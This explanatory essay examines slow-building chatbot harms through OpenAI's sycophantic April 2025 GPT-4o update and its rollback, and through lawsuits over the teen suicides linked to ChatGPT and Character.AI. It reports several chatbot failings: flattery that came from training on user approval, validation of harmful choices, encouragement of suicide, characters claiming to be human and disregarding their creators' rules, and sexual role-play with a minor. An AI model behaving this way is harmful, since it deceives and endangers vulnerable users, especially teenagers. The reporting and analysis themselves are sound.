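# Chatbot harms that build up slowly and that quick rollbacks miss

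## The claim that AI would be made safe by ordinary engineering

Some chatbot faults come to light within hours, while others stay hidden for months. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days after users complained publicly. That same month, Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts their allegations that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, began confiding in it some months later, and came to depend on it while it displaced his family and friends and encouraged his suicide. OpenAI responded with a statement about where its systems "can fall short" and how it meant to improve them. The flattery reached all users at once, but the harm the Raines describe developed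 over about seven months and became public more than four months after their son's death.

People who build AI have argued that it will become safe the way aircraft and cars did, with companies releasing it, finding its faults and fixing them. The withdrawn update looks like a good example of that process. Whether this engineering claim also covers a harm like the one the Raines allege depends on what its proponents said, and they were often talking about something else.

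### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. He was comparing AI to cars as early as 2016. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quoted a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "many stupid engineering mistakes", rather like building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a thousand-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. LeCun had tagged the post as not really serious.

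LeCun gave a fuller version in spring 2023, in a Twitter reply to the physicist Max Tegmark. He wrote that worrying about how to control superhuman AI was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and that safety would come through iterative refinement, "as with every new technology". He conceded that "getting that slightly wrong may hurt some people (as cars and airplanes have)", but said it would not wipe out humanity. He did not expect the work to be easy, just as it had not been for jetliners. In another post that year, he objected to the idea that anyone could "solve" the problem in four years, since nobody had solved turbojets or cars in that sense either.

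In his reply to Tegmark, LeCun also wrote that, in the worst case, engineers would find no good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. Readers argued over this sentence in the comments on Mowshowitz (2023), *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a record of LeCun's dispute with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One reader took the sentence to imply zero risk. Another separated the view that no threat exists from the view that people will see the threat and stop, and thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would hold back. LeCun seemed to expect plenty of warning. In June 2023, he told the BBC that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it", Electronic Specifier reported.

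LeCun made the aircraft comparison in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, in response to Yudkowsky's fear that a superintelligent system would escape human control as soon as somebody switched it on. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet and sending a thousand people across the ocean in it without a test flight, which no sane engineer would do. Airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. LeCun's plan for AI was to hard-wire objectives and guardrails so that a system could not produce an output that broke them. Much of the engineering he describes therefore happens before the public uses a system, though his reply to Tegmark accepts that some people will get hurt.

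He was also not talking about ChatGPT. He told TIME that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, were an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines. He has since left Meta and become executive chairman of AMI Labs, which works on a different design. On The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast, he dismissed the idea that more training could turn language models into superintelligence. According to the summary of another interview, French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he believes they are "intrinsically unsafe". Because he made no promise about chatbots, the chatbot cases can test only his general premise that new technologies become safe through refinement, with a tolerable number of injuries along the way.

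### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI did apply the argument to its own products. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI planned to release successively more powerful systems, gain experience of running them, and learn about their risks from real use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", which it hoped would avoid a situation in which society had only one chance to get a very powerful system right. It said gradual release would also let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

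"Low" here means low compared with the stakes of later, stronger systems. OpenAI did not write that its current products could do no grave harm to an individual. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Its examples of such harms were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers. They did not include harm to users from talking to the product.

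Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the case more bluntly to Stanford students a year later. "We ship imperfect products," he said in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), but he added that a very tight feedback loop lets the company learn and improve. He called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best". As models grew more capable, he expected to need smaller and more frequent updates, with closer attention to how people used them, and he admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to do this. His host, Ravi Belani, asked whether he feared a cataclysm more, or something subtle and pernicious, such as TikTok's effect on attention. Altman chose the subtle dangers because "we're more likely to overlook those". He said he didn't think people had known to look out for TikTok's effect. His own method has much the same weakness, since a feedback loop can correct only the problems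 somebody thinks to look for.

OpenAI made the most careful statement of this claim in 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasted two views of how AGI might arrive. If AGI came in one sudden jump, it would be sensible to treat existing systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI had done when it at first withheld GPT-2 over fears of malicious use. If AGI was one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers would learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI had adopted the gradual view, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It promised to monitor systems continuously after release, and it borrowed the use of several layers of protection from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

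OpenAI qualified this claim, though summaries of its position tend to leave that out. It was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that present training methods would produce well-behaved systems without special effort, and it called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. It sorted failures into misuse by humans, AI that acts against human values or intentions, and disruption of society. A chatbot that gradually harms its user could fall into the second category, misaligned AI, which for OpenAI includes systems that influence people to do things they otherwise would not. But OpenAI did not mention mental health or users' attachment to the product.

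On 11 April 2025 Altman repeated the argument at the TED conference. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety*, he said that we learn to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", the same words OpenAI had used in 2023. He said he was "very proud of the safety track record". His interviewer, Chris Anderson, objected that a record from weaker systems is little evidence about systems whose power is growing fast. Both men were talking about catastrophic risks. Earlier in the conversation Altman had praised a new memory feature, through which ChatGPT would "get to know you over the course of your lifetime". Adam Raine died on the day of the talk, a coincidence his parents point out in their complaint, according to Hendrix.

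### Five things that have to go right

Taken together, these statements amount to a chain of five expectations:

1. Faults will occur. LeCun and Altman both said so outright.
2. Somebody will notice them. OpenAI relies on feedback and on monitoring after release. LeCun's comparisons take noticing for granted, because nobody can miss a crashed airliner.
3. Engineers will find the cause. LeCun pointed to the mechanics and thermodynamics that lie behind a reliable turbojet. For AI the science is younger, and OpenAI conceded in 2025 that safety is often "harder to measure" than skills such as solving maths problems.
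4. The company will fix the fault, either by repairing the system or by withdrawing it.
5. The harm in the meantime will stay limited. LeCun's limit was the survival of humanity, and OpenAI's was that stakes were relatively low. Neither put a number on how many injured people would be too many.

The process of finding and fixing a fault can fail at any step. A company may notice a fault but misread its cause, or understand the cause but hesitate to fix it because customers like the product as it is. By April 2026, OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet was publicly acknowledging that incidents could happen despite safety testing, and in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) he described a proposal to report them much as aviation does.

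Whether harm stays limited depends on how long the remaining steps towards a repair take. Suppose a fault seriously harms a fraction *p* of a chatbot's *N* weekly users each week, and *T* weeks pass before the company repairs it. The number of people harmed is then roughly *N* × *p* × *T*. At TED, Altman put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. At a hypothetical rate of one user in a million each week, a fault would harm about 500 people if the company fixed it in a week, and 13,000 if it took half a year. A fault that most users never encounter can therefore seriously harm many people if nobody notices it for months.

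LeCun gave TIME an example of a feedback loop that had worked on a social harm. He said Facebook's systems had gone from automatically detecting about 25 percent of hate speech to taking down 95 percent of it in around five years. Engineers had a great advantage there because a reviewer can judge whether a single post is hate speech, and thousands of such judgments can be used to train a detector. Harm that builds up over many conversations is harder to judge because no single message reveals it. If a chatbot tells a lonely teenager one evening that it understands how he feels, most people would find that harmless, even kind. The same message may be harmful if he hears it every night for five months and has stopped talking to his friends, but a reviewer who sees only one night's messages cannot tell the two cases apart.

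### Training, private conversations and updates

A large language model first learns, from an enormous quantity of text, to predict which words come next. Companies then train it further on human approval. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the system adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes) to favour the kind of output they rated well.

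Approval is an imperfect guide to quality because people may like an answer for being correct and useful or for agreeing with them, and a rating does not record which. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings will make the model more agreeable. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own good. OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that some of its changes were meant to reduce sycophancy, out of concern that telling vulnerable people whatever they want to hear can damage their mental health.

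Other people rarely see this gradual harm happen. People who see a social media post can object to it, but a chatbot conversation has only one human participant, who may be the person least able to see that something is going wrong. Friends and parents usually see none of it unless the user shows them. Other users do not get the same replies, because the model responds to what each person has written. The company can scan the messages with software, since they pass through its computers. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged many of their son's messages for self-harm while the conversations were still going on. But users reasonably expect that company staff are not reading their conversations, and with hundreds of millions of users, staff could read only a tiny share anyway.

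A company can update its chatbot by training the model further, which changes its parameters, or by rewriting the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's messages. Because the model runs on the company's computers, a new version can reach every user without anyone installing anything. Sometimes an update makes the chatbot behave worse, which engineers call a regression. The company can then do a rollback, which means withdrawing the update and restoring the earlier version. This makes faults easier to reverse for software makers than for the engineers in LeCun's comparison. A carmaker with faulty brakes has to get the cars back into the workshop, while a chatbot company that has kept the old version can restore it within hours or days.

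A rollback removes only what the update added, so the earlier version returns with any faults it already had. A rollback also cannot undo the conversations people had with the withdrawn version. If a harm has grown over several versions, there may be no regression to reverse, and the company has to build something new instead. Users may not welcome the change. Fortune reported that after GPT-5 arrived, some users complained that OpenAI had gone too far in curbing ChatGPT's personality, and that Altman promised to bring some of it back.

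## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what its rollback restored

In spring 2025, most ChatGPT users were talking to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and kept changing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. One came out on 27 March 2025 and another on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI internally called the March update GG and the April update HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI withdrew HH within days and restored GG.

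### Release, ridicule and reversal

OpenAI began releasing the update, HH, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Its release notes described the model as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", and Altman posted that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. That Friday a user told him that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that he also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively.

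Over the weekend, users competed to find the most absurd praise. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* collected other examples, including a reassuring reply to someone who claimed to have saved a toaster rather than three cows and two cats. A more serious screenshot appeared to show ChatGPT telling a user it was "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. Anyone could test for the fault by typing in a bad idea, or recognise it from a screenshot.

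On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. It replaced an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published both versions, which another user had got ChatGPT to reveal. OpenAI later said that the old phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, explained on X that a prompt could not fully fix sycophancy learned in training because it is stored in the model's parameters.

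The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. Free users got the earlier version first, and paying users got it on Tuesday. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wrote that the whole episode lasted about three and a half days.

Other conspicuous chatbot faults have been caught and fixed about as quickly. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its first users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges on 17 February, the day after his column about it appeared. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours. Detection and repair took from under a day to ten days in these cases, and outsiders did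 much of the detecting.

### The cause OpenAI gave

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second explanation, on 2 May, described the training in some detail.

OpenAI finishes each update with reinforcement learning, in which several weighted reward signals score the model's answers. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave) or liked by users. For HH, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in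 check".

A signal can lose its influence in this way even if nobody alters it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. The frank answer scores higher when *w* is below about 0.43. Just above that value, training starts to favour the flattering answer, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. A small change in the training recipe can therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

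Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, thought OpenAI had probably built a model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then let GPT-4o over-optimise against it, so that GPT-4o learned to give whatever answers the predictor scored highly. He also quoted John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with thumbs buttons. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in it that a paid rater doesn't.

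OpenAI called all this an "early assessment". HH also included changes to memory and newer training data, and each component had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from the OpenAI teams that analyzed HH, who decided they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That makes the thumbs signal the best-supported cause, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without it, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

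### Why the tests favoured HH

HH reached the public because it did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured. It was one of a few candidates with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

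OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave small groups of users different versions and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told the Times that users preferred responses from the version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs-ups and then used thumbs-ups to help judge whether the training had worked. A version that had learned to flatter would score well because of that fault. The other measures offered little protection, since people who enjoy flattery may also pick the flattering answer from a pair and use the chatbot more often.

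Later experiments suggest that many people enjoy flattery from chatbots, at least at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Just under 55 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third it would have received in an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

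In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked with an ordinary AI, an "objective" one and two that were sycophantic to different degrees, for between three and four exchanges on average. The objective AI scored lower than the ordinary one on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust, but the ordinary AI also had higher average scores than both sycophantic ones. People seem to punish bluntness more reliably than they reward heavy flattery, which may be why testers liked HH but it was still mocked. One commentator quoted by Fortune guessed that people prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons but find them annoying when they get them all the time.

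Some OpenAI staff noticed the problem before the update was released. Before a release, experienced employees talk to the new model at length and judge how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off. One member told the Times that it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language.

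The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but were more concerned about tone and style, and that its hands-on tests did not explicitly cover sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, the team had identified the problem before release, and OpenAI understated what it knew in its published account.

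Managers weighed good numbers against a few colleagues' unease and went with the numbers. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Lambert found the decision easy to understand, because AI researchers make their living by improving measurable scores and feel exposed when they rely on a hunch. He rejected the suspicion, common among people he knew in AI, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only when users objected. He wrote that the people who train models' behaviour were not thinking about retention at all.

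The Times reporting is also consistent with a view between those two. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for him. If engineers produce many versions for other reasons and the company keeps the one that brings people back most often, it will tend to keep a flattering version whenever flattery brings people back, even if nobody intended the flattery.

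### What the rollback restored

OpenAI told users on 29 April that they now had a version "with more balanced behavior". The restored version, GG, was more balanced than HH, the April update it replaced. But Altman had complained about the last couple of updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI went back no further than GG because that update had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, dates the restored version to November 2024. March 2025 is more credible, because OpenAI said it had returned to the previous version, and its release notes list 27 March as the last improvement to GPT-4o before HH.

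Users had been complaining about GG for at least a week before they received HH. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces a post from 18 April that called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) reposts an article dated 21 April. eWeek linked the tone to the March update and mentioned Reddit threads with thousands of votes in agreement. Yet Willison noted at the time that, on the day of its release, GG took second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between competing models' answers. Like HH after it, GG was popular in these comparisons but annoyed people who read many of its answers.

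So the rollback removed the replies that were so flattering that strangers laughed at them. It also removed whatever HH had added to the more serious behaviour that OpenAI described on 2 May as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". GG's milder agreeableness remained, as did the practice of choosing versions partly by what users preferred. That practice was older than the thumbs signal. In August 2024, OpenAI had recommended an update to GPT-4o because users tended to prefer it, while admitting that it could not say exactly how the responses differed.

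The milder version was also harder to catch, because the people most affected by it might never complain. In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Those users were delighted, and would presumably have given ChatGPT a thumbs-up if the company had asked them to rate it.

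Nobody has published a side-by-side measurement of HH, GG and their predecessors, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Later tests do show that GPT-4o kept much of the fault. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations, and had research assistants grade every reply. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other bad behaviour per turn as its replacement, GPT-5. They ran these tests months after the rollback, and also found that the same model, reached through OpenAI's interface for developers, could behave quite differently two months later. Their result for GPT-4o therefore can't be assumed to hold exactly for GG.

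*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o remained the default until 7 August 2025. That was 100 days after the rollback, whereas HH was in use for roughly four days. HH may have been much worse for each user, but with the same number of users, it would have had to harm people at more than 25 times the weekly rate of the version that followed it for the rollback to have addressed most of the harm. No rollback of HH could have helped Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its release.

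Going back further than March might not have been enough either. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to climb soon after GPT-4o first appeared in May 2024. These posts do not by themselves show harm, and many describe real help. The researchers also make no formal claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. But OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had not seen people use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" as much a year earlier. When Dai and colleagues ran a statistical alarm over the old posts in date order, it went off for therapy on 29 October 2024, six months before the April 2025 update.

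## Character.AI and its teenage users

OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update because it had kept the previous version. Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers, had no comparable version to restore when Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued over the death of her fourteen-year-old son. She argued that the product's intended design was dangerous, not that an update had made it so.

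### Characters made by users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, and opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Character.AI lets people choose among millions of characters, whereas ChatGPT gives everyone the same general assistant. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, writes that the characters are largely made by other users.

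*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) describes how users make characters on Character.AI. The user types in a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and an opening greeting, and can add a longer "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. The company's language model then writes every line except the greeting. Users can also invent a persona to play in the conversation. Some characters are for adventure or romance, and others offer something closer to counselling. One called "Psychologist" had received 78 million messages in a year by January 2024, according to The Decoder.

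Users' conversations with a character are private even from its creator, who can see how many people have talked to it but not what they said. Gülen (2024) reported in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* that in December 2024 parents could not see their children's use either.

Shazeer also argued for learning from release. In a May 2023 interview that Garcia quotes, he said the company wanted to get the product to customers as quickly as possible and "let people figure out what it's good for". Garcia alleges, citing press reports, that Google, concerned about safety and fairness, had declined to release an earlier chatbot the two men had worked on. LeCun's answer to the worst case was that engineers will not deploy a system they find unsafe. If Garcia's account is right, Google did hold back, but the engineers left and released a similar product themselves.

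### Sewell Setzer, April 2023 to February 2024

Most of what is public about Sewell Setzer III's use of Character.AI comes from his mother's complaint, which has not been tested at trial. She believes he started on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned fourteen. By May or June he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit his school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was tired and inattentive in class. Late in the year he began using snack money to pay $9.99 a month for the premium version.

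His parents saw that something was wrong, and in November and December he had five sessions with a therapist. The therapist, who did not know that he used Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and recommended less time on social media. His parents thought of such products as a kind of game.

He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleges that this character told him it loved him, and that the product drew him into sexual role-play even though he had mentioned his age in chats. She also alleges that after he mentioned suicide, the Daenerys character kept bringing it up and once dismissed a doubt he expressed. He wrote in an undated journal entry that he could not go a day without the character.

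On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year after he got into trouble at school. He tried to get back onto Character.AI through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to do so, and he died that evening.

Those last messages could be read as dialogue from a fantasy romance. Slow harm is harder to recognise in role-play than in conversations with a general assistant, because a declaration of love or despair may belong to the story, to the user's own life, or to both.

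It is uncertain how much the chatbot contributed to his death. The journal is good evidence that he was attached to it, because he was writing for himself. His decline followed his first use of the app, but this is weaker evidence that the app caused it, because a teenager who is becoming depressed may also retreat into an app. The conversation records are also incomplete. Users can edit a character's replies, and some of the replies Garcia recovered are labeled "edited", so she could not tell what the model had originally written. She expected the company to have the originals.

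### What Garcia alleged and how the company answered

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. She mainly alleged that the company had deliberately made its characters seem human. They wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and the app displayed the three dots that usually show someone is typing. When users asked, many characters insisted that they were real people. She also objected that the company did nothing to confirm users' ages, and that until about July 2024 it rated the app as suitable for twelve-year-olds.

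She argued that the founders knew the risk. They had co-authored a Google paper which noted that people bring social expectations to humanlike programs "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". If so, a notice reminding users that a character is artificial will do little to prevent attachment.

Garcia's lawyers also tested the app for about two hours. In June 2024 one tester opened an account as a thirteen-year-old and created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone. The character kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Two hours of testing by one side in a lawsuit cannot show how often this happened, but it illustrates how little control users may have over the characters they create. Garcia needed to establish this lack of control because American law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post.

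The complaint lists changes that she says would have reduced the danger at little or no extra cost. The company could have stopped characters from using "I" and "me", removed the typing dots and hesitations, dropped the realistic voices, given clearer warnings and restricted sexual material to adults. Age limits and warnings would have left most of the product unchanged, but a character that never said "I" would hardly have been one of the "AIs that feel alive" that the company advertised.

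The day after Garcia sued, the company wrote that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users". A spokesperson told Decrypt that it could not comment on pending litigation (*Character AI Imposes New Safety Rules After Teen User Commits Suicide*, 2024). Its lawyers asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred all her claims. They also argued that Character.AI was a service and so outside the law on defective products, and that the company had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige it to protect him. They objected, too, that Garcia had not claimed that she monitored her son's technology or usually read warnings.

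### The May 2025 ruling

In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so the judge made no finding about what had happened to Sewell.

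On free speech, the court first agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller may defend its customers' rights. The company then had to show that a chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media, because the Supreme Court has protected both media. The judge said the company had to explain how they were alike. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music.

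The Florida judge reasoned that speech had to express something, and that it was unclear whether a language model's output did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. She wrote that an algorithm that removes posts under its owners' rule carries out their choice about which messages to exclude. But if the owners let an AI that relies on a language model decide, she thought it less clear that any human had made such a choice. The Florida judge thought Character.AI's output resembled the second situation, and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". The company could still argue the point again with more evidence.

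Whether Character.AI was a product matters more for slow harm. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so a company is not strictly liable for them as it would be for a faulty water heater. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver. The judge likewise allowed Garcia to sue over Character.AI's design, including the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. In the judge's view, the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

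A family that sues over a chatbot's design doesn't have to find one message that caused the harm. But design may be hard to separate from expression in practice. When a character tells a boy that it loves him, the words are expression, but they also reflect a design decision to build a chatbot that talks like a person in love.

The court also held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and were in a position to control it. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had supplied part of the technology and had knowingly helped. The judge dismissed one claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother.

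### The other families and the company's safety measures

After Garcia, other families sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. Fortune (2025) described a case brought by two Texas families over children aged 11 and 17. The families alleged that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. A reviewer or filter could recognise a message like that on its own. The company's early safety measures were better suited to such messages than to an attachment that had grown over ten months.

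Character.AI announced new safety measures on 23 October 2024, a day after Garcia sued. They included better detection of messages that broke its rules and a notice telling users how long they had been chatting. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* also describes a response to keywords related to suicide. Harrison Dupré tested this suicide warning for the news site Futurism and found that it rarely appeared, even when the testers stated an urgent intention to die. In December 2024 the company introduced a separate model for under-18s, with stricter filters and more conservative responses, according to The News International's *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits*. The company was still developing parental controls at the time.

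Garcia did not think filters addressed the main problem. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee in September that companies had designed chatbots to hook children, through humanlike mannerisms, long conversations, detailed memory and sycophancy that constantly validated their emotions.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and it would also introduce age checks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about a tenth of its 20 million users. The company said it was responding to news reports and to questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It did not concede that the chats had harmed anyone. If the concern is right, content filters alone cannot prevent all of the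 harm.

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer first uses Character.AI | 14 April 2023 | |
| He dies | 28 February 2024 | 10½ months |
| Garcia sues | 22 October 2024 | almost 8 months |
| Company announces new safety measures | 23 October 2024 | 1 day |
| Company announces a separate model for under-18s | 12 December 2024 | 7 weeks |
| Open-ended chat ends for under-18s | 25 November 2025 | 11½ months |

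Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors more than 31 months after Sewell first used the service, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within a few days. For the first 18 of those months, the public had no complaint to read and no screenshots to ridicule. Character.AI announced new measures within a day of Garcia's suit, so it had presumably been preparing some of them already. It took another 13 months to address the suit's main concern, the open-ended relationship between a child and a character.

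Reverting to an earlier version would not have ended the harm sooner. People used Character.AI for its characters, role-play and private, unlimited conversations, and nothing in the complaint suggests that an earlier release was safer than the one Sewell used. The company eventually removed the central feature for all minors but kept it for adults.

That remedy was also risky. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that lawyers for the families worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on their characters. Sewell had died five days after losing his phone. Unlike withdrawing a flattering update, which may annoy the people who liked it, withdrawing a character can be hardest on the users it has already harmed.

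### Settlement, Kentucky and bankruptcy

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. In October 2026 Harrison Dupré described the case as settled.

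In a joint statement, the company and the families' lawyers said they would keep working together on young people's safety. Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether the design had contributed to Sewell's death, and the judge would not return to the question of speech. Families have brought similar suits against OpenAI, which has no verdict from Garcia's case to cite.

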